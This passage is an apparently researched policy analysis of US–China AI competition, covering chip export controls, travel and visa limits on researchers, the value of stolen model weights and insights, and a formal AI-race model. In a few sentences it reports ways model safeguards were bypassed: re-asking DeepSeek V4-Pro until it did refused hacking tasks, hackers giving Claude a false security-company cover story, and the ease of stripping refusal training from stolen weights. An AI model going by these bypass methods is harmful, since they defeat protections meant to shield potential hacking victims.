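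To enforce the control, BIS expects chip sellers to investigate their customers' customers. A seller has to find out how the data centre checks its clients, including who ultimately owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The check also has to cover intermediaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence may be necessary when a non-Chinese customer uses rented machines to train or supply models for a Chinese company. A data centre in Johor may struggle to find this out, since its customer has no duty to describe every client.

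Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to any user in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. BIS sees the greatest risk in these countries that someone will pass the chips on. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS may add other countries and restrict imports from governments that tolerate evasion.

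The rule has some gaps. It covers exports, and chips in an American data centre have not left the country, so National Law Review concludes that the rule does not stop Chinese companies from renting them. The rule also deliberately lets data centres provide Chinese companies with unlimited computing power for systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. These systems use the same kinds of chips as language models, so officials would have to trust the operator's account of how the chips are used.

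The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity over the internet was a service, not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. BIS can answer that it is regulating what happens to the chips, which it clearly controls, but this argument is less convincing when the chips arrived years ago and only the customer has changed.

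BIS also now interprets its 2023 rule more broadly. It says the rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has told companies that didn't get one to report themselves. Many operators had thought such contracts were legal. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about past deals contestable, and a court may have to decide whether a company could have known about an interpretation that BIS had not clearly published.

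### Why DeepSeek is not on the Entity List

The government can also restrict a company by putting it on the Entity List. American suppliers then need licences to sell it controlled technology, and officials rarely grant them. In 2025 a committee of several US departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, relays a Reuters report that by June 2026 the Trump administration had not listed them because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. The committee's approval suggests several departments found the case persuasive, but the public has not seen their evidence.

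Listing DeepSeek would cut it off from some American products and warn other companies against dealing with it. It would add less to the controls on AI itself. DeepSeek already needs a licence to buy the most advanced chips because it is Chinese. It could still read published research and download open-weight models, because the regulations cover neither. It could probably still send requests to an American model if the developer let it, because BIS has treated computing over the internet as a service.

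The government has also used the list in trade negotiations. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, which would have made it harder to avoid the list through a subsidiary. That November it suspended the change for a year. In exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China agreed to suspend its new controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. The deal may have been good for the United States, but it means that a Chinese developer's place on the list depends partly on what China can offer or threaten.

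### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The most direct evidence comes from anonymous sources inside or close to two Chinese companies, whom Reuters quoted on 26 November. According to the Reuters story, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai had planned to release its next main model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One source said that American developers' safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new rule could push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. A source estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027.

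The rule was only a week old when these claims appeared, and existing data centres could seek permission until February, so it can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model it follows, and ordinary difficulties with a larger model could have contributed to the delay. Z.ai released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, that week. The delays the sources blamed on lost compute were forecasts, and Moonshot's longest one assumed a complete loss of access, which the rule does not impose.

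The sources may also have had reasons to blame Washington. A company behind schedule would rather cite American restrictions than its own mistakes, and employees who want the rule softened may exaggerate its effects. But Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. A source who says that safeguards against distillation are slowing the company down contradicts that public position, which makes the claim somewhat more believable.

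Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the US government-funded broadcaster VOA that safeguards against distillation and a loss of compute affect different stages of development. The safeguards slow the later training that improves an existing model, so their effects appear first. A loss of compute mainly affects the long initial training of a new model. If he is right, the rule's main effects would appear only in 2027, and GLM-5.5 would for now mostly show how well American developers guard their outputs.

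If Moonshot's release interval doubled, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot would then be another three months behind American developers, provided that each release was as competitive as before. The delay would be noticeable, though smaller than the doubled interval suggests.

Companies already appear to be changing their plans. The Business Times cites reports that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. To get round the obstacles, Moonshot has tried to rent more computing power in Europe, where the data-centre rule applies but the five-country requirement does not, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. One source said Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta as it became harder to collect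 outputs from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Smuggling is another way round the rule. The Cipher Brief reports that in October 2025 a Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, seven times as many as the new threshold allows. The Cipher Brief also relays a report that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, allegedly taken from sham data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such data centres. The guilty pleas show that large-scale smuggling was possible, but they don't show that DeepSeek took part.

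China's own chips are the most important alternative in the long run. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Chinese manufacturers still cannot supply enough computing power for training. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to adapt their systems to its Ascend chips, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad. The rule may therefore hurt Moonshot badly and DeepSeek much less. The United States has also tried to limit Huawei's market. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could violate American export controls and lead to prison, though the warning has little force inside China.

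Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to grow at first, but China's AI industry to become less vulnerable to American controls later. Both effects are plausible, so it is hard to judge the policy from a single year. A clearer test would be whether a Chinese developer can train a leading model entirely on domestic chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out, because systems built on those chips have to run reliably for long periods, not just perform well in short tests.

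### China's controls on algorithms

China restricts exports of AI know-how more directly than the United States does. It keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The restrictions cover sales, investments and technical cooperation as well as the transfer of files. In August 2020 the government added several kinds of speech and text processing to the catalogue, along with technology for recommending content to individual users.

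Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its export control catalogue three weeks after President Trump ordered Americans to stop dealing with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video service TikTok, and while he was pressing it to sell TikTok's American business. TikTok's algorithm was a large part of what a buyer would have wanted, so the change gave Beijing a veto over the sale. When TikTok's American business moved to a new joint venture in January 2026, ByteDance reportedly licensed the algorithm to it instead of selling it. An export control on know-how can therefore work when a known company wants to make a public deal and needs official approval. The United States treats the same technology as harmless in its rule of November 2026, which lets Chinese companies rent unlimited computing power for recommendation systems.

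China has been much more relaxed about language models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and others publish the weights of leading models, and the government has not publicly used the catalogue to stop them. It may value the foreign users and influence that open-weight models bring, or think that models behind the American frontier contain few secrets worth protecting. The second reason would weaken if a Chinese developer took the lead. The government could then restrict future releases, but it could not recall weights that users abroad had already downloaded.

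## Do limits on researchers help the state that imposes them?

Governments also try to control know-how by controlling the people who have it. The United States limits which foreign researchers may enter and what they may work on. China recruits specialists abroad and, according to press reports, makes some of its leading AI staff ask permission to travel. Limits on a few people who know very valuable secrets can help the state that imposes them. Broad limits by nationality probably harm the United States more than they help it, because a large part of its research staff comes from China and few of those people are known to have taken anything. China's travel limits are too new to judge.

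### Where leading AI researchers come from

The usual baseline is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China. The tracker samples researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a selective AI conference, and treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field. It defines a researcher's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* give further figures from the same data.

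| Share of top-tier researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| With a first degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| At US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| With a Chinese first degree, among those at US institutions | 27% | 38% |

Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions made up 16 percent of the whole top tier in both 2019 (0.59 × 0.27) and 2022 (0.42 × 0.38). But China was producing far more top researchers by 2022, so the share of them working in the United States fell from about 55 percent to 34 percent. The number working there probably still rose, because NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, up from 1,428 in 2019.

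These figures are old for a fast-moving field, since researchers submitted the 2022 papers before ChatGPT came out. Counting conference papers also misses engineers, as well as researchers at frontier developers who no longer publish their best work.

Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, checked what had become of the researchers already in the United States. Of the 675 people in the 2019 sample, 100 had a Chinese first degree and did research at an American institution. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Historically, around 90 percent of Chinese students who took doctorates in the United States have stayed, so years of political tension had hardly changed the rate for this group. However, a head count is a poor measure of what a country gains or loses when the most talented researchers move.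 One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI.

By contrast, most DeepSeek researchers whose affiliations are known have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the researchers credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they found, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American one at some point, 31 of them for just one year. An update by the Hoover Institution (2026) covered seven papers and 356 authors. It found affiliations for 271, of whom 145, or 53.5 percent, had only been at Chinese institutions. Eighty had an American affiliation, and most of those now work in China.

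The update concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave. This sample cannot show that, because people who write papers for a Chinese company will mostly be people who ended up in China. Carnegie started with people in the United States and found that most stayed. The DeepSeek data is better evidence that China can staff a leading developer largely with people it trained itself, whom American visa rules never affected.

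Some individual records also look wrong. Zegart and Johnston list DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among researchers who moved back and forth between the two countries, although public biographies describe a career spent in China. They place other DeepSeek authors at a Boston children's hospital and at the drug company Otsuka. OpenAlex may have merged the records of people who share a name. If so, the study overstates DeepSeek's American ties.

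### American limits on entry and hiring

In 2018 the US State Department began limiting some visas for Chinese graduate students in robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing to one year. Presidential Proclamation 10043, from May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's strategy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate courses in science and engineering each year. Because the ban depends on the institution, students can lose a visa over their university's military research even if they took no part in it.

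Policy since then has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The same month, the Department of Homeland Security proposed admitting foreign students for at most four years at a time, though a doctorate often takes longer.

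In September 2025, Trump also put a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The fee was initially for 12 months and applied mainly to people outside the country. It applied to every nationality, so it was not a security measure. A frontier developer can easily afford it for someone it pays millions, but a university or a small start-up may hire somebody else.

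The deemed-export rule also limits hiring, but employers must still obey laws against discrimination. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export checks had placed unfair demands on some non-citizens. The United States also restricts its own citizens and permanent residents, who since October 2022 have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.

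AI companies also vet their own staff, and most of what is known about this comes from the press. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened staff screening out of concern about Chinese espionage. Suspicion can drive people away even without a formal limit. The physicist Yao Shunyu wrote in October 2025 that he had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic's public statements about China accounted for about 40 percent of his reasons. His move was no loss to the United States, because he joined another American company.

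### China's recruitment and travel rules

China has paid scientists to come from abroad since the 1990s, and in 2008 it started its best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor, Qiming, offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Linwei Ding applied to a similar programme in Shanghai. Most people who join these programmes steal nothing. Young recruits went on to publish more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more money and larger teams, according to a 2023 study in *Science*. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign specialists in science and technology come without an employer's invitation.

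China has also put new limits on leaving the country into written rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026 and are translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on exports or technology transfer in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The same article sets bans of six months to three years for two other kinds of offence, but no time limit for the technology ban. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they can withhold all of this if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

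Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether the article applies only where someone has broken export rules. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese centre on trade controls, says it covers threats to national security even without a violation. The translated text requires a violation, and the law firm CMS reads it that way in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). The difference may not matter much, because China's main exit law already lets officials stop anyone who might endanger national security from leaving. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses the rule only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

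Bloomberg has reported broader limits. In May 2026, citing unnamed sources, it said that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. The Straits Times carried the story as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which says officials chose these people for their importance to the country and not only for their rank. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Business Standard republished that report as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, which notes that this is not an outright ban and that nobody knows how many families it affects. The industry ministry did not respond to either report.

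No published rule sets out this approval system. 宋 and 管 (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the September regulation created no general requirement to get permission to leave. Bloomberg's first report also came four months before the regulation took effect, so if the sources are right, the system rests on other powers or informal pressure.

The best-known case is Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, and Beijing later demanded that Meta undo the purchase. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China during an investigation. The travel ban gave Beijing leverage over people whose company had already left. But it also gave other founders a reason to move abroad early and stay away while a deal is pending.

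### What a state gains and loses by refusing one researcher

Suppose the United States is deciding whether to keep a Chinese researcher out of a job at a frontier developer for five years. If it admits the researcher, the country gains their work but accepts some chance that they will pass valuable secrets to a rival. If it refuses, it loses the work, and the rival may get it instead. Refusing makes sense if

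p × L > V + q × R

where p is the chance of a serious leak, L is the damage it would do, V is the value of the researcher's work, q is the chance that a refused researcher works for the rival and R is the harm to the United States if that happens. Let L be $1 billion, V $10 million, q 50 percent and R $10 million. The right side is then $15 million, so refusal pays only if the chance of a leak is above 1.5 percent.

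Vetting is a third option. Suppose it prevents half of all leaks, costs $50,000 per person and wrongly rejects 2 percent of honest applicants. The total cost is then about $350,000 per applicant, most of it the value lost by rejecting honest people. The table gives the average gain or loss compared with admitting the researcher without vetting.

| Chance of a serious leak in five years | Refusing everyone | Vetting everyone |
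|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$14 million | +$0.2 million |
| 0.5% | −$10 million | +$2.2 million |
| 1.5% | 0 | +$7.2 million |
| 5% | +$35 million | +$24.7 million |

All of these inputs are invented, but the example shows that q matters less than the chance of a leak and the damage a leak would do. Changing q from zero to 100 percent moves the break-even point only from 1 to 2 percent, while the other two could each easily vary a hundredfold between jobs. A graduate student working on methods that everyone will publish has almost nothing to leak, so a state that refuses that student loses a researcher and gains almost no security. Refusal is easier to justify for someone who can reach the weights of an unreleased model and whom a foreign service has already approached. For most jobs in between, vetting does better than refusal in this example, provided that it stops a fair share of leaks.

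Losing a researcher to a rival does little harm on average, but losing a few of them can do enormous harm. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the United States revoked his security clearance on suspicion of communist ties, then kept him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. If one refused researcher in 1,000 were worth $10 billion to the rival, that alone would add $10 million to the average cost of a refusal.

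Limits on leaving work differently, because a state that keeps its own researcher at home still has that person's work. An exit ban also blocks some of the easiest ways to leak or be hired away, such as a private meeting with a foreign company or intelligence service. But it doesn't prevent leaks by email, and much of the harm to the state comes from how the ban affects people it never stops. If an exit rule keeps five researchers from emigrating but persuades six Chinese researchers abroad not to return, China has fewer researchers than it would without the rule. Bloomberg's report similarly warned that engineers with ambitions abroad may decide to leave earlier in their careers.

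Broad limits also seem to restrict the wrong people. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a Singaporean analyst called Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving across borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs move less. He thinks this mainly stops the spread of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together. That could help the United States keep rivals from gaining experience of running large training jobs, which is hard to steal. But a first-year student brings very little of this experience to a rival, and the United States could lose decades of the student's future research.

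### What happened under the China Initiative

The best test of a broad campaign is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to find and prosecute Chinese economic espionage. The initiative caught spies, and the department counted among its cases the prosecution of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who tried to get aircraft-engine secrets from GE Aviation's staff. A jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

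Many other cases had little to do with stolen technology. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, partly because some cases were unfinished and some accused hackers were in China, where American courts could not reach them. But prosecutors also had a poor record against academics accused of hiding Chinese jobs or grants. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a few months later.

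The most famous conviction was of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent. He had lied about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan. His sentence included six months of home confinement. After serving it, he joined a Tsinghua University graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025, so China gained his expertise even though the prosecution succeeded.

When the department ended the programme, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said he had found no sign that bias had influenced decisions to prosecute. He accepted that grouping the cases under the name of one country had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

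Scientists of Chinese descent also left the United States in greater numbers. Yu Xie and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023 that almost 20,000 who had begun their careers there left between 2010 and 2021, judging by the addresses on published papers. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621. According to a Stanford research brief, departures rose 75 percent after the Initiative began, and about two thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China. Xie's team also surveyed about 1,300 Chinese American researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped run the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. In a separate 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 percent of researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the government.

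The Initiative was one of several reasons to leave. Departures were already rising before 2018, Chinese universities had more money, and the pandemic separated people from their families. A 75 percent increase would mean about 1,100 of the 2,621 departures in 2021 were above the earlier level. If the Initiative caused only a tenth of those, the United States lost about 110 scientists because of it that year. By the end of 2021, the programme had produced only about 40 convictions, many for false statements or tax offences.

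In 2018, the National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed foreign ties. Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that biomedical scientists in the United States who had earlier worked with colleagues in China then produced less influential research than similar scientists whose partners were in other countries. This suggests that the investigations harmed the work of scientists who stayed in the United States.

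None of these studies looked specifically at AI. The Carnegie sample suggests that top AI researchers reacted less, perhaps because American companies pay them so well. Nobody can count the thefts that the Initiative deterred. If it prevented even one as damaging as the $1 billion leak in the example above, it could have been worth losing a hundred scientists. But an FBI official called Ding's 2026 conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage, so the Initiative had apparently produced no such convictions.

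### Vetting people and selecting by nationality

The case for vetting is strong, because a foreign state can put pressure on people who would never help it willingly. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. A researcher in San Francisco whose parents live in Shanghai may be loyal to an employer and still be vulnerable to threats against the parents. Ignoring this risk would leave both the researcher and the company exposed.

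Nationality may therefore carry some information about risk, but it is a poor basis for excluding people. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and 380 of them studied in China, the same share as in MacroPolo's 2022 sample for the United States. Suppose also that 0.5 percent of these 380 would steal secrets, compared with 0.1 percent of the others. The developer would then expect 1.9 thieves among the 380 and 0.6 among the other 620. Excluding everyone who studied in China would remove three quarters of the expected thieves. It would also remove about 378 honest researchers, more than a third of the staff, and some of them would probably go to work for a Chinese rival.

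Such a filter also misses people who steal for money or for a foreign service that has recruited them. The man who stole hacking tools from an American defence contractor and sold them to a Russian broker was Australian. A visa check would not have stopped Ding either, because he was already a permanent resident.

Unfair suspicion seems to produce errors in court as well. Andrew Kim, a lawyer who examined Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, found that about a fifth of defendants of Asian heritage were never convicted of espionage or another serious crime, compared with about a tenth of other defendants. The sample was small, and prosecutors may drop a case for reasons other than innocence. A false accusation can end a career even if the defendant is later acquitted.

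Under a fairer system, everyone with access to valuable secrets would answer the same questions about outside jobs, foreign funding, debts and pressure on relatives, and could challenge any answers held against them. Chinese-born staff would still face more follow-up questions, because more of them have family in China. But the questions would at least be about things a person can explain or change, such as an undeclared second job like Ding's.

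## How much would a thief gain, and does theft make the race more dangerous?

A state that stole a frontier model's weights could run the model for as long as it liked and remove its safeguards. According to 2026 measurements, though, anyone could download an equally good model about four to seven months after the original came out. Stolen insights stay useful for longer, but only to a thief with enough chips to train models. The best-known formal model of an AI race implies that theft can make a disaster more likely, because a leader with a rival close behind can do less safety work without losing its lead. In later formal models, a smaller lead does little harm or even helps under some conditions, but nobody has tested any of these models on real AI developers.

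### What stolen weights are good for

A thief could do with a stolen closed model what anyone can do with an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that users can run an open-weight model on private machines, adapt it to particular tasks and remove its safeguards. Developers of closed models monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users, but they do this on their own servers, so a thief running the model elsewhere would avoid these controls. The stolen weights would still include the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but this is often easy to undo. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. If the hackers who told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company had held its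 weights, they would not have needed a cover story.

Using the stolen model for espionage would also be cheap. AISI built a simulated company network and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at the advertised price. If a thief's running costs were similar, 10,000 attempts would cost about $850,000. Real attacks would fail more often because the simulated network had no active defenders, but an intelligence service could afford many failures.

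The number of chips a thief needs depends on how the stolen model will be used. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model, and 16 leave some working space. If 16 chips produce 10,000 tokens a second in total, they could serve 200 analysts or hackers at once, at 50 tokens a second each. At that rate, giving 2,500 tokens a day to 700 million people, roughly the number who use leading AI systems every week, would take more than 32,000 chips running around the clock. A spy agency could therefore get most of what it wants from a stolen model with a few racks of chips, but a country that wanted to use the model across its economy would still need large data centres.

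Weights also don't show how to build the next model, because they are the end result of training and don't include the data, the code or the record of failed experiments. A thief could train the stolen model further or distil it into a model of its own, but a new generation would still need its own training run. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours to train, and a run of that size would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than three months.

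This would change if the stolen model could itself do AI research, which Anthropic thinks plausible from early 2027. The thief could then use it to do that research, but would still need chips to run the experiments.

### How fast a stolen model ages

A stolen model is worth most while no free model is as good. Several groups have measured how long that lasts by finding the age of the closed models that the best open-weight models now match.

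| Test | Published in 2026 | How far the best open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May | 4 months on average |
| 70 short hacking tasks (AISI) | July | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks on networks (AISI) | July | Just under 7 months |
| Understanding furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October | 6 to 7 months |

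The first figure comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is based on a different test from AISI's, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

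The true gap may be larger than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 set a new standard among open-weight models but was still far behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test of offensive hacking.

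Months are also an uneven measure of progress. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

All these lags start on the day a closed model goes on sale. A spy who took a model three months before its release would have seven to ten months before an open-weight equivalent appeared, and longer if the developer never released the model widely. For China, the lag roughly measures how much time a theft would save, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models and would probably reach the same level by themselves. Some of them may also have better unpublished models, in which case a theft would save less time.

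A few months can matter a great deal in hacking. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. If an attacker stole a model on the day of its release, defenders would have no time to prepare against that attacker, and they might not know about the theft.

### What stolen insights are worth in chips

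Better training methods let a developer reach the same performance with less computing power. If they cut the computing power needed by a factor of g each year, stealing t years of insights multiplies a thief's effective computing power by gᵗ. If g is 3, a company that steals a year's insights can train as good a model on 10,000 chips as it could previously have trained on 30,000.

Estimates of g vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition had halved every 16 months since 2012, which makes g about 1.7. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months puts g between 1.8 and 5.3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief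 executive, guessed in early 2025 that g was about 4.

| Yearly improvement | 4 months of insights | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Chips worth 1.2 times as much | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3 times |
| 5.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.6 times | 5.3 times |

In the middle row, a company with 20,000 chips that stole seven months of insights would gain the equivalent of about 18,000 more chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, those would cost $540 million, if export controls let the company buy them.

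The threefold estimate is probably too high, because part of the improvement is already public. If shared techniques and company secrets each account for half of the yearly growth, in line with *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, stealing a year of secrets is equivalent to having √3, or about 1.7, times as many chips. Small developers would gain even less if the largest improvements appear only at large scale.

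Insights and weights therefore suit different thieves. Weights are most useful to a state that has enough chips to run a frontier model but not to train one. Insights multiply the thief's existing training capacity, so they are most valuable to a large developer that is short of chips, as several Chinese companies are. They also carry over into every later model, but a thief that loses its access will start falling behind again as its rival makes new discoveries.

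### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of what a shrinking lead does to safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on precautions. The model has three main quantities:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
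- Safety effort, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 1, the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

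A lead of 0.6 means that the second team would have to give up 60 percentage points of safety to draw level with an equally careful leader. When two teams can see each other's capability, the leader's safety follows from what the second team, or laggard, would do:

1. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety effort of s. To overtake, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ.
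2. If it does so, its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ. Success is worth 1, so overtaking is worth s − Δ on average.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the laggard. Holding back is therefore worth (1 − e)s.
4. The laggard holds back as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s. This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
5. The leader takes no more risk than it needs to, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

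With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 percent.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.6 | After a theft cuts the lead to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula, Δ/e capped at 1, without writing out every step. Their model takes each team's capability as given and does not include theft. But since only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, a theft that halves the lead is exactly as dangerous as doubling the enmity.

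The percentages depend on how much time safety precautions take, which nobody knows. If dropping every precaution would save a developer a year, a seven-month lead is about 0.6 on this scale and a lead of two and a half months is about 0.2, as in the example. If it would save only one month, even the shorter lead is well above 1, and the leader can take every precaution after the theft. Someone who thinks that making AI safe takes only a little extra work has much less reason to worry about this effect than someone who thinks it takes years.

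### When knowing more makes things worse

Spies bring back a rival's secrets and also information about its progress. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these average chances of disaster.

| Enmity | Maximum capability, µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
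|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a team could easily be ahead already and would then be taking risks for nothing. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. If teams know each other's capabilities too, even two strong teams cut corners when they are close. But this openness can be safer than private knowledge when capability differences are small and enmity is moderate, as the last row shows.

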